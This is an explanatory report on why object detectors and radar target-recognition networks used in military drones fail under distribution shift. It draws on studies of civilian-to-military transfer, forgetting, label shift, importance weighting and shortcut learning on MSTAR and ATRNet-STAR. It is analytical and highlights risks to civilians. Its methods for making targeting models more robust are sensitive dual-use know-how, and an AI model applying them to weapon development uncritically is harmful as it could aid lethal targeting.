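Much of this effort would be unnecessary if civilian models already recognised military vehicles well. Liezenga and colleagues tested whether they do, using images from STORE, a European Defence Fund project. The test set contains 3,316 frames from 80 videos, filmed at a military site in France and near a test facility in Norway. The frames show tanks, armoured carriers, howitzers, civilian cars and people. The images are not public, so no downloadable model can have been trained on them.

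The researchers tested six versions of YOLO, a popular family of fast detectors, and two detectors based on DETR, a newer design. They ran each one as downloaded, then again after fine-tuning it on VisDrone, a collection of civilian drone images from Chinese cities and suburbs. Civilian and military datasets use different labels, so the researchers merged the labels into two classes, "person" and "vehicle".

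The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and summarises precision and recall over all confidence thresholds. A detection counted as correct only if its box and the annotated box shared at least half of the total area they covered. Of the detectors tested as downloaded, the best was a version of RT-DETR, which scored 29.3 overall. Fine-tuning on civilian drone footage raised scores on images taken from the air and lowered them on images taken from the ground, as these two examples show.

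| Detector | Images filmed from | As downloaded | After fine-tuning on VisDrone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR (R50) | Air | 17.5 | 27.1 |
| RT-DETR (R50) | Ground | 26.9 | 18.9 |
| YOLO11 (X) | Air | 13.3 | 18.8 |
| YOLO11 (X) | Ground | 26.7 | 10.6 |

The models did worst on small objects seen from the air. On a stricter version of the score, no model reached 10 on these objects, with or without fine-tuning. This is a problem for drones, because most of their targets appear that way on camera.

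All the aerial images came from France and all the ground images from Norway, and many of the Norwegian images showed snow, so the study cannot separate the effect of viewpoint from that of place. The box rule also made some detections look worse than they were. A model that had never trained on tanks might draw its box around the hull and leave out the barrel, which lowered the overlap even though an operator would still have found the detection useful.

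Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. Their results show that civilian data was not enough, but they trained none of their models on military images, so the results do not show how much such training would help. The merged classes also made the test easier than real targeting, because a detector could have scored 100 without being able to tell a tank from a bus.

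### Training on images that nobody filmed

Images of some military subjects, such as a new vehicle or an unusual kind of camouflage, are hard to get. Developers can fill part of the gap with synthetic data, meaning images that software has generated or altered. For years, they mostly made these by rendering 3D models of vehicles. Generative AI can now edit real photographs instead, and each edited photograph keeps the original's class label, which reduces the annotation work.

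In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) tested whether such edits could prepare a detector for camouflage it had never seen. They took a detector with broad civilian pretraining and fine-tuned it on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles, 24 for each of 15 types. It scored 86.6 on new photographs of uncamouflaged vehicles but 56.8 on photographs of camouflaged ones. (These scores average over several overlap requirements, most of them stricter than the one in the table above, so they can't be compared with the scores there.) The team then used an image editor to add foliage, netting or patterned coverings to copies of the training photographs, and trained new detectors on a mixture of originals and edited copies.

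With the better of two editors, the score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, and the score on uncamouflaged ones did not fall. The edits recovered 13.1 of the 29.8 points lost to camouflage, a little under half. Drawing black bars across the training photographs instead raised the score to 62.6, so a good part of the benefit came from training on partly hidden vehicles, and realistic camouflage added the rest.

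The edits worked best for foliage and netting, which are presumably common in image generators' training data. For multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering, the edited pictures were less convincing, and the detector's score fell from 75.4 to 70.9. It rose to 76.5 after the team fine-tuned the editor on 14 pairs of images. The scores varied a lot between the three training runs of each setup, so the fall and the recovery could both be partly due to chance.

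The test also differed from what a drone would see over a battlefield. It used 303 web photographs of camouflaged vehicles, mostly close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle was plainly visible, so the hard part was telling similar types apart, not finding them. Stein and colleagues used only one detector. They chose which version of each model to keep by its score on uncamouflaged images, which they acknowledge was not ideal and which may have hidden some of the benefit. But the main result is for the best of several mixtures, apparently picked by its score on the test photographs, which would inflate the result slightly.

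Synthetic images can also help when real footage exists but cannot be moved. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports that the Swedish company Scaleout and the French company AI Verse plan to combine synthetic images with federated learning, in which each site trains on its own footage and shares only the resulting model changes. The companies want to use this for counter-drone and reconnaissance models because footage from active operations is often too sensitive or too bulky to send elsewhere. Neither technique provides examples of things that nobody has filmed or thought to generate.

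### What fine-tuning can damage

The fall in scores on ground images after training on drone footage is a mild case of catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose earlier abilities when it trains only on new data. Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, measured a severe case in a system that spots drones with a thermal camera. They trained it on three public datasets in turn. Its average precision on the first dataset was 67.3 after the first round of training, 64.0 after the second and 6.8 after the third.

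The third dataset consisted almost entirely of tiny, distant drones and had no large ones. Within one pass through it, the detector had almost completely lost the ability to find large drones. It also learned very little from the new dataset, on which its best score was 8.3. The fall after the second round was much smaller, perhaps partly because the researchers had protected the model in that round by penalising it whenever its outputs differed from those of a frozen copy of the old one. They did not try the second round without this penalty, so its contribution is unclear.

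The weights moved less in the third round than in the second, although the model forgot about 17 times as much, so a penalty on distance from the old weights might have achieved little. Nguyen and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model forgot because no large drones were present to reinforce what it knew about them, and small changes elsewhere in the network were then enough to break that knowledge.

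Fine-tuning can also hurt a model's accuracy in conditions it has never trained on. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared changing all of a pretrained network's weights with changing only the last layer, which turns the network's features into an answer. Across ten image-classification tests, changing all the weights gave higher average accuracy on images like the training data (85 percent against 83) but lower average accuracy on images from different conditions (59 percent against 66).

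A toy model shows the mechanism, called feature distortion. Suppose the right answer is the sum of two visual cues, a and b, and the model computes v × (p·a + q·b). Pretraining has correctly set p and q to 1, but the last layer's multiplier, v, starts at 0.5 and should be 1. In every fine-tuning image b is zero, perhaps because snow covers that part of the vehicle. If training can change only v, it raises v to 1, and the model then weights both cues correctly.

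If training can change every parameter, v and p rise together until their product is 1. With very small steps, this happens at about v = 0.83 and p = 1.20. The images contain no information about q, so it stays at 1, and the model undercounts b by 17 percent. The model makes no errors on the snowy images, so the developer has no reason to suspect a problem until spring.

Kumar and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for simple two-layer networks. They suggest training the last layer first and then the whole network, so that v is already about right when the features start to train, and the features change little. In their tests, this two-step method was on average 1 point better than ordinary fine-tuning in familiar conditions and 10 points better in unfamiliar ones. The advantage depends on good pretrained features and a large change in conditions. With weaker features,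 or conditions close to the training data, ordinary fine-tuning could beat training the last layer alone.

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of categories also makes a detector worse at naming other objects. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned general detectors on civilian datasets of 247 images each, then tested them on everyday objects outside those datasets' categories. One detector's average precision on these objects fell from 55.6 to 7.2. It still put a box on 78 percent of them, down from 98 percent, so most of the loss was in naming objects rather than locating them. A model fine-tuned only on tanks and howitzers might still detect a tractor but no longer identify it as one. A test set that contains only military vehicles would not reveal this.

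Developers can also fit a model too closely to one region through the way they choose between versions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that has trained on many kinds of terrain but whose developers validate it only in temperate Europe. Repeated tuning then fits the system to Europe, and it may perform badly in tropical settings that were in its training data. This is an argument in a position paper, which offers no measurements.

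Bui and colleagues' results give this some indirect support. When they compared pairs of fine-tuned versions of one detector, YOLOX, the version with higher accuracy on the new dataset was also better at detecting other objects in only 12 to 21 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. For another detector, accuracy on the new dataset predicted almost nothing about performance on other objects. The tests used everyday objects, not theatres of war, but the selection process is the same, and picking the model with the best score in one setting can mean picking the one whose performance has dropped most elsewhere.

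### Keeping what the model already knew

The most widely used defence is replay, which mixes some old data into each new round of training. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their third round with 300 of the first dataset's more than 148,000 training images mixed in, divided equally among tiny, small, normal and large drones. The drop on the first dataset shrank from 60.5 points to 31.1 when an algorithm picked typical examples of each size, and to 22.1 when they picked at random within each size. Covering every size seems to have mattered more than choosing typical examples, although they ran each version only once.

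Replay also did better in other studies. *Latent Replay Detection* (2026) compared methods for training object detectors in stages. By its measure, forgetting was 85.3 percent with plain fine-tuning, 76.8 percent with elastic weight consolidation, and 54.2 and 48.6 percent with two methods that replay stored data. *RECALL* (2026) tested robots that act on camera images and written instructions. After training on new data alone, the robots succeeded at 56.4 percent of the tasks they had already been good at, against 95.6 percent with replay. On the tasks the new data was supposed to teach, they succeeded 0.4 percent of the time, against 49.2 percent with replay.

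For a targeting model, replay would mean keeping examples from every season, front and sensor, as well as examples of civilian vehicles. Replay requires the old data, which can be hard to get where governments restrict access. If a British company trained a model on Avengers Labs and later wanted to adapt it in Britain for another theatre, it would have no Ukrainian footage to replay.

Averaging the old and new weights requires no old data. Bui and colleagues set each weight to three quarters of its new value plus a quarter of its old one. This improved coverage of other objects in every combination of detector and dataset they tried, and lowered accuracy on the new task by at most 2.47 points. They also tested a penalty on distance from the old weights. With the YOLOX detector, at equal accuracy on the new task, averaging covered 72.5 percent of the other objects and the penalty covered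 61.1 percent. With Faster R-CNN, the penalty did better.

Their repair included the network's normalisation statistics, which are running averages that keep signals inside the network at a suitable level. These statistics change with the images the network processes during training, and a penalty on the weights does not restrain them. Bui and colleagues tested the statistics separately from the weights on only one detector, and restoring the statistics accounted for most of the repair. Nguyen and colleagues found that the statistics shifted more than the weights while their drone detector was forgetting. The evidence covers only two detectors, but protecting the weights alone may leave the main cause of forgetting in place.

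Keeping several models avoids forgetting, because training a summer model leaves the winter model unchanged. The Avengers team's collection of small models already works somewhat like this. But the collection keeps growing, and every model needs its own data, tests and approval. A person or a program also has to choose the right model for each flight. That is easy when the choice depends on the camera, which the crew knows before take-off, but harder when it depends on what the drone will find, such as half-melted snow or a road full of refugees. The collection may not include a suitable model for those conditions.

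## Why accuracy in one war does not predict accuracy in the next

A model that retains everything it learned can still do badly on a new front. Its test score is an average over the scenes in its test set, and the new front may have different terrain, different traffic, or vehicles that have changed hands. To describe these changes exactly, let x be an image and y its correct label, such as "military" or "civilian" in one system and "enemy" or "friendly" in another. P(x) is how often each kind of image appears, P(y) is the share of each class, and P(y|x) is the probability that a label is correct given the image.

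### Three kinds of shift

In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. If an army moves its model from a forest to a desert, the images show sand instead of branches, but the correct label for a tank is the same. A model that labeled every possible image correctly would need no correction. Real models lose accuracy because, as *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (Piratla, 2022) explains, their training data are finite and contain shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training images but aren't part of the object. If the tanks in the forest footage usually stand at the end of freshly churned tracks, a network may learn to detect the tracks instead of the tanks. A change of viewpoint can also reduce accuracy. In an experiment that Piratla cites, a standard detector's average precision on a sofa ranged from 0.1 to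 1 depending on the camera angle.

In label shift, how common each class is, P(y), changes, while how each class looks, P(x|y), stays the same. When fighting moves from an evacuated area to the edge of a city, tanks and vans look as they did before, but there are many more vans. This changes the best guess for unclear images. A blurred truck that would probably be military in an evacuated area is probably civilian on a city ring road. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) give a medical example in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, where a cough is weak evidence of pneumonia in a normal month but much stronger evidence during an epidemic.

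In concept shift, P(y|x) changes because the facts behind the image have changed. If Ukrainian troops capture a Russian tank and crew it themselves, the image stays the same, but the correct label for Ukrainian forces changes from "enemy" to "friendly". Colijn and Podar (2025) mention changes in uniforms and legal definitions in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*. A uniform the model has never seen is arguably closer to covariate shift, but it is concept shift if one side adopts a pattern the other side used to wear. A better camera would not help in that case, because the image no longer contains the information that separates friend from enemy.

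These changes often occur together, and a model can encounter them without moving to another front, since the environment changes during a conflict. An enemy may also cause them deliberately. Which kind dominates matters because the remedies conflict. Under label shift, a model's confidence scores need correcting for the new mix of vehicles, but under covariate shift, accurate scores remain accurate and the same correction would make them less so. Lipton and colleagues point out that adapting a model to new, unlabeled data is impossible without some assumption about what has stayed the same.

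### The same detector in heavier traffic

Suppose a detector has a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, and checks 1,000 vehicles in each of three settings. In the third, the surroundings also reduce recall to 70 percent and raise the false-positive rate to 10 percent.

| Setting | Military vehicles | Correct target calls | False target calls | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
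| Front line, 30% military | 300 | 270 | 35 | 89% |
| Edge of a city, 2% military | 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Edge of a city, weaker detector | 20 | 14 | 98 | 12.5% |

Precision falls from 89 to 27 percent only because a smaller share of the traffic is military. The detector still misses the same share of military vehicles and wrongly flags the same share of civilian ones, so a developer who rechecked only those two rates would find nothing wrong. To restore 89 percent precision at the same recall, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5 percent to about 0.24 percent. In the third setting, seven of every eight vehicles the detector flags as targets are civilian.

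Confidence scores go wrong in the same way. Suppose the model has good calibration at the front line, so that 90 percent of the vehicles it scores at 0.9 there are military. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, gives the standard formula for converting such a score to a new mix:

new probability = (q/p)·s / [(q/p)·s + ((1 − q)/(1 − p))·(1 − s)]

Here s is the old score, p is the old share of military vehicles and q is the new share. With s = 0.9, p = 0.3 and q = 0.02, the numerator is 0.06 and the denominator is 0.06 + 0.14, so the probability is 30 percent. Working in odds gives the same result. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. At the front line, the odds before looking at the image were 3 to 7, so the image multiplied them by 21. At the edge of the city, the odds start at 2 to 98, and multiplying them by 21 gives 3 to 7, or 30 percent.

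A weapon with its threshold at 0.9 would therefore attack some vehicles that are more likely civilian than military. Keeping the intended 90 percent standard would mean raising the threshold to about 0.995 on the old scale. Few test images may score that high, which would make it hard to check whether scores in that range are still reliable.

The formula requires q, the military share of vehicles in the new conflict, but nobody is counting military vehicles in a city under attack. Lipton and colleagues showed how to estimate q from unlabelled images. If the detector flags 6.7 percent of all vehicles, then 0.9q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.067, which gives q = 0.02. This works even with a mediocre detector, as long as its error rates stay the same in the new conflict and every class in the new data also appeared in training. They tested the method on handwritten digits and small photographs after changing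 the class shares artificially, so in most of their tests the error rates stayed the same by design.

When error rates change as well, the estimate can be badly wrong. The weaker detector in the third setting flags 11.2 percent of vehicles. A developer who used the old error rates would estimate that 7.3 percent of vehicles are military and that precision is 59 percent. In fact, 2 percent are military and precision is 12.5 percent.

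Even a developer who knows the new share can't be sure how to correct the model's scores. In credit risk, lenders can often estimate how many borrowers will default but not which ones. Tasche shows that more than one adjustment makes the scores average out to the known share, and that the right one depends on the kind of shift. He also offers a partial check, based on the fact that pure label shift leaves a model's ability to rank cases unchanged. If a labelled sample shows that the model ranks military vehicles above civilian ones less reliably than before, something else has changed too.

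The formula also starts from the model's own scores. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), classifiers are often overconfident and need calibration first. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) measured how much this matters by resampling five public text datasets to change their class shares. For Jev, a commercial classifier that gives probabilities for a list of options, a correction without labels cut the calibration error by 2.7 and 1.8 percentage points on the two datasets where calibration was worst, but made no clear difference on the other three. Recalibrating on labelled examples reduced the error far more.

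Iqbal and colleagues concluded that, for the models they tested, changes in class shares mattered less than existing calibration errors. This qualifies the example above, but their models chose among 3 to 22 text labels, and the shifts in their main tests were moderate. Identifying a rare target among heavy civilian traffic is harder.

### Reweighting old footage

For covariate shift, the classic remedy is importance weighting, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to a paper by Shimodaira in 2000. It counts each old image more or less heavily according to how common such images are in the new setting:

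w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Suppose 80 percent of a model's old footage shows forest and 20 percent shows open steppe, and the model gets 5 percent of the forest images and 20 percent of the steppe images wrong. Its average error is 8 percent. The new front is 20 percent forest and 80 percent steppe, so each forest image gets a weight of 0.25 and each steppe image a weight of 4. With these weights the average error is 17 percent, which the developer should expect on the new front if nothing else changes. The developer can also use the weights in training, so that errors on steppe images count more. Only the old images need labels, because unlabelled footage from a few reconnaissance flights can show how common each kind of scene is.

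Now suppose the new front is 10 percent forest, 40 percent steppe and 50 percent desert, and the old footage contains no desert. For a desert image, p_old(x) is zero, so the ratio is undefined. The calculation still runs because it uses only old images, and it returns an error rate of 8.5 percent. If the model gets 60 percent of the desert images wrong, the true error rate is 38.5 percent. No choice of weights can fix this, because the old footage has no desert images to weight.

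*Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves in general that the weighted loss equals the loss in the new setting when the old data cover everything in the new data, and is always too low when they don't. In a toy experiment with points on a grid of four squares and training data from only two of them, weighting still worked when the pattern in those two squares happened to extend to the others, but failed completely when it did not. The paper's own method separates out the new examples that lie outside the old data and trains on them directly. It did better, but it needs labelled examples from the new setting.

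Having a few desert images in the old footage is only slightly better than having none. If 5 of 10,000 old images show desert and half of the new ones do, each of the five gets a weight of 1,000. Together they account for half of the result, so one wrong label among them would matter a great deal. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) describes this sensitivity to one or a few examples as a reason why weighting can perform poorly in practice. Shimodaira proposed raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1. A power of one half reduces a weight of 1,000 to about 32, which makes the result more stable but leaves part of the shift uncorrected.

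The weights are also hard to estimate for images because each image has thousands of pixel values. Jiao, Kang and colleagues note in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) that the weights have to reflect every change in the input, including changes irrelevant to the answer. If the new drones stamp the time in a different corner of the picture, that alone could change the weights. Their method first trains a network to reduce each input to the features that predict the label, then estimates the weights from those features. It had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six datasets. But it still assumes that the old data cover the new, so even a perfect version could not adapt a model to the desert if the old data contain no desert images.

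### A mathematical limit on the new error

Importance weighting relies on the right answers staying the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped that assumption and asked how large a model's error in a new setting could be. For a model h that answers a yes-or-no question, they proved that

error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + ½d + λ

The term d is a divergence, a measure of how different the old and new images are for models of this type. To define it, take any two such models and compare how often they disagree on old images with how often they disagree on new ones. Half of d is the largest gap that any pair of models can produce. The last term, λ, belongs to the best shared model, meaning the single model with the lowest total error over both settings, and is that total. (The full theorem adds a term for estimating d from a limited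 number of images, which shrinks as the number grows.)

The bound holds because h can be wrong on new images only where the best shared model is wrong or where the two models disagree. They disagree at a rate at most ½d higher on new images than on old ones, and on old images they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h on new images is therefore at most its error on old images, plus ½d, plus λ, the sum of the best shared model's errors on old and new images.

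If the old error is 5 percent, half the divergence is 30 points and λ is 4 percent, the new error can be at most 39 percent. It could also be 6 percent, or lower than the old error. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so a high limit doesn't prove that a model will fail. Precision can also be poor when the limit is low, because a small overall error can include many false target calls if real targets are rare.

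Developers can estimate d without labels by training a classifier to tell old images from new ones. If the classifier does little better than guessing, the divergence is small. But a modern network can probably tell forest from desert almost perfectly, and if the targeting model is just as flexible, half the divergence approaches 100 points and the ceiling becomes useless. To tighten such limits, *ODD* (2025) discounts the new images that overlap with the old ones, which improved its estimates of accuracy. A guaranteed version would need an accurate measure of the overlap, which is hard to get for data as complex as images.

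λ is harder to find out. As *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes, measuring it usually takes at least some labelled data from the new setting. Suppose a model labels vehicles as enemy or friendly, and one type of armoured carrier, which makes up 20 percent of the vehicles on a front, changes sides halfway through the war. If the model was perfect before, it is now wrong about 20 percent of vehicles. The footage looks the same as ever, so d is zero, and the old error is zero too. The whole problem is in λ, which is 20 percent because any single model must get the carrier wrong in one of the two periods. A developer with only unlabelled video would have no sign that anything had changed.

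Ben-David and colleagues also studied training on a mixture of plentiful old data and a few labelled examples from the new setting. Giving the new examples more weight reduces the effect of differences between the settings, but makes the results noisier because there are so few of them. With the best weighting, their upper limit on the error is no higher than with the new data alone or with all examples weighted equally. This supports collecting even a few labelled images from a new front and keeping the old ones in training.

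### How far broad training helps

Models often do better in new conditions than these limits guarantee, especially when their training was broad. Piratla explains that the more settings the training data cover, the closer the nearest of them is likely to be to a new one. For a model trained on steppe, snow, farmland and suburbs, semi-desert may differ only a little from terrain in the training data. Very large models trained on very large datasets have also produced impressive results on unfamiliar data.

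Some of those results may come from tests that resembled the models' training data. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) examines a popular test that adds blur, noise, weather effects and compression to photographs. Collections of hundreds of millions of web images already contain all of these, so a good score may only mean that a model trained on similar pictures. The paper introduces a new test with six artificial distortions that are very rare online, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles of other pictures. Across 58 vision models, accuracy was much lower than on the older test and varied far more from model to model.

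But the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers, who looked at each picture for 2.5 seconds. In earlier studies, people had usually done better than the models. This is good evidence that some large models can handle distortions they have rarely encountered, and newer ones may do better. However, the task was to sort pictures into 16 everyday categories such as dogs, boats and chairs, which is easier than finding a vehicle ten pixels long and deciding whose it is. The strongest models may also be far too large for the chip in an expendable drone, and fine-tuning a broad model on one front can remove part of its advantage on others.

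Models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on unfamiliar data too, but not reliably enough for an army to simply pick the model with the best test score. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that this pattern often results from averaging, and that it did not hold for some groups of similar images within standard test collections. In a targeting system, for example, a new model could raise average accuracy from 80 to 86 percent while falling from 80 to 50 percent on civilian vans parked near trenches, if those vans made up 5 percent of the images. According to MIT's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers separated such groups from images that are simply hard to classify.

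Shortcuts also make it harder to predict a model's accuracy from unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared prediction methods and found that they failed on datasets where a misleading feature was strongly tied to the label. When it tested one category at a time, which removed most of that tie, the predictions matched the true ranking fairly well, with average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. The methods therefore work worst when a developer most needs a warning, for instance if nearly every truck near a trench in the training footage was military.

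Training on more settings can also reduce accuracy. Piratla notes that as the number of settings grows, fewer features may work in all of them, so a model built for every setting may be less accurate in any one than a model built for that setting alone. More data can worsen errors from concept shift too. If the other side now uses the armoured carrier, every extra image of it from the first half of the war trains the model to assign it to the wrong side.

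As data age and lose value, developers have to choose between a large dataset and a recent one. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a RAND study for the US Air Force, found this problem in data on network intrusions and malware. Where only recent data are useful, there is less to train on, which limits how well the system can perform. The study recommends splitting a dataset into segments to measure how quickly it loses value, then using that rate to estimate a system's shelf life, the time until it needs complete retraining. Attack software may well change faster than tanks do, so these results are of little use for estimating how long a targeting model would last.

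## Experiments on recognition under changed conditions

Field results rarely show how much a particular change reduces accuracy, because several things change at once and nobody knows what every object really was. In an experiment, researchers know what every image shows and what they have changed. Much of the public work on recognizing military vehicles uses radar images instead of video. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends pulses from a moving aircraft, drone or satellite, and software combines the echoes into a picture of the ground. It works at night and through cloud. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, and the pattern changes a lot with the radar's viewing angle.

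### Scoring 99 percent on MSTAR

The usual dataset is MSTAR, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released publicly in the 1990s. More than half of studies in this field still rely on it, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). It contains radar images of ten types of vehicle from nearly every compass direction, mostly Soviet-designed armour plus a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, a network trains on 3,671 images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal, then has to name the vehicle in 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Recent networks get about 99 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

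The score is weak evidence of performance in the field because the test images are so similar to the training images. A change of two degrees barely alters a vehicle's appearance, most of the public images come from one grassy site, and the vehicle is always in the centre.

The ground in an image can also reveal which vehicle is shown. Researchers warned in 2004 and 2005 that MSTAR's training and test images share the same clutter, meaning the radar echoes from the ground around the vehicle (Shaya, 2026, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*). A network can therefore learn which patch of grass goes with which vehicle, an example of shortcut learning.

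Shaya tested how well a network could identify vehicles from the surrounding grass alone. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained and tested a modern network on what remained. It still identified the missing vehicle 73.3 percent of the time. A network trained on only the central 64 by 64 pixels, which contain the vehicle, scored 98.5 percent, almost the same as the 99.1 percent for whole images.

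These results show what a network can do with the ground, but not how much a network trained on whole images uses it. Shaya cites an earlier experiment by Belloni and colleagues that comes closer to measuring this. Blanking out the ground cut a trained network's accuracy from 98 to 33 percent, and blanking out the vehicle cut it to 27 percent. The blank areas themselves may have caused part of both drops, since the network had never trained on images like that.

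### New scenes

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, spent nearly two years building ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle, including cars, buses, vans and trucks, in five scenes: a city, a factory, woodland, bare soil and sandstone. They imaged the vehicles from four angles (15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees) and in two frequency bands. Some vehicles are off-centre in the images, and trees or buildings partly hide some of them. The published total of 194,324 images includes each image in two coordinate systems, so only about 97,000 are distinct.

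The team tested ten networks, first on conditions like those in training and then with one condition changed.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy of the ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| Random 70 percent of all images | The other 30 percent | 76.4–96.4% |
| Sandstone and bare soil | City, factory and woodland | 12.9–33.6% |
| 15 degrees | 30, 45 and 60 degrees | 21.8–43.1% |
| One sixth of compass directions | The other five sixths | 14.9–29.0% |
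| One frequency band | The other band | 60.9–89.2% |

A new frequency band lowered scores much less than a new scene or viewing angle. In woodland, where the dataset has only 11 of the vehicle types, seven of the ten networks scored below 7 percent. SARATR-X, the best network in familiar conditions, scored 19.5 percent on new scenes. HDANet did best on new scenes, although it had scored only 89.1 percent in familiar conditions. It was also trained to separate the vehicle from its surroundings.

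The first row probably overstates accuracy, because a random split, like shuffling video frames, can put near-duplicates in both the training and test sets. The scene test also gave the networks fewer training images, and for 29 of the 40 types those images came from sandstone alone. But a network Shaya trained on the same two scenes scored 96.8 percent on held-back images from them, so a shortage of images is unlikely to be the main problem.

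Shaya then repeated the blanking experiments on ATRNet-STAR, using a square of 80 by 80 pixels around each vehicle.

| Test | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

A larger and more varied dataset did not remove the shortcut. With the vehicle blanked out, a network still picked the right type out of 40 in 63.3 percent of images from familiar scenes. Some of this accuracy may come from the vehicle's shadow. When the radar looks down at 15 degrees, a shadow on flat ground is nearly four times as long as the vehicle is tall, so it can extend beyond the blanked-out square. But the background barely helped on new scenes, which suggests that most of the useful information was specific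 to the training locations.

Removing most of the background raised accuracy on new scenes from 22.8 to 30.8 percent, with gains in all three scenes. But the vehicle-only network had scored 94.7 percent on the training scenes, so it still lost about 64 points on the new ones. Liu and colleagues point out that walls and trees can block part of a vehicle's echo or add their own echoes to it, and blanking out the surroundings cannot undo that. The square kept around each vehicle also included some ground. The typical vehicle's box is 45 pixels on each side, so about two thirds of the square is not vehicle.

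Shaya also tested whether a network pretrained on radar images would rely more on the vehicle than one pretrained on photographs. SARATR-X, which had trained on about 180,000 radar images, relied more on the background. With the vehicle removed, it scored 4 to 6 points higher than the other network. The two scored about the same on whole images, so the usual score would not have shown this difference.

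### The network that learned the weather

The best-known story about shortcuts also involves tanks. In the usual version, US Army researchers trained a network to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods. It classified all the photographs held back for testing correctly, but did no better than chance on new ones from the Pentagon. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because the photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

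This probably never happened. For *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Jeff Kaufman looked for the source and found a 1992 article in which Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus tell the story, call it a "legend" and give no source. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many other versions, which differ on the decade, the country, the kind of tank and even whether the tanks appeared in sun or under cloud.

The story may have grown out of a real project. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and a colleague built a system at Philco-Ford to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin later recalled a talk from about that time on a network that detected tanks, possibly the same project. Fredkin told the speaker that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. There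 is no sign that anyone confirmed this. Kanal remembered the Philco-Ford system as working well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The team had also studied ways to remove overall brightness from the images, which makes this mistake less likely.

The tale still circulates as fact. Piratla retells it as an anecdote, with a footnote to Kaufman's article, which doubts it.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also argues that the story exaggerates a real problem. Developers now usually start with a network pretrained on varied photographs and randomly brighten or darken the training images, so they would be unlikely to field a network that detected only brightness. The article recommends using real examples of biased datasets instead. MSTAR is a good example because it involves military vehicles, has measured results, and has been the subject of published warnings since 2004. The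 failures are less dramatic than the one in the legend because the networks do learn something about the vehicles. Shaya's network got most images of new scenes wrong but still scored far above chance.

### Missing angles

Weapons will often view targets from angles that are missing from their training images. To measure how much this harms recognition, Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of ATRNet-STAR's four vertical angles and tested each network on the angles left out of its training. Every network got 230 images of each vehicle type, regardless of how many angles it was trained on.

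Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. The number of training angles made little difference. At a gap of 15 degrees, networks trained on one, two and three angles averaged 57.9, 57.5 and 56.3 percent. In a test at 45 degrees, training only at 30 degrees gave 71.0 percent accuracy. Adding images from 60 degrees, on the other side of the test angle, gave 71.3 percent. Adding images from 15 degrees instead lowered accuracy to 63.9 percent, because they replaced images from 30 degrees, which were more useful.

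Results varied widely around the averages. Networks transferred well between 30 and 45 degrees, but none got above 41.6 percent at 60 degrees, even when the nearest training angle was only 15 degrees away. Shaya kept the number of images fixed and did not test whether extra angles might help if they came with extra data, so the results are not strong evidence against broad training. They do suggest that a developer with a limited budget should first collect images taken near the angle at which the system will operate.

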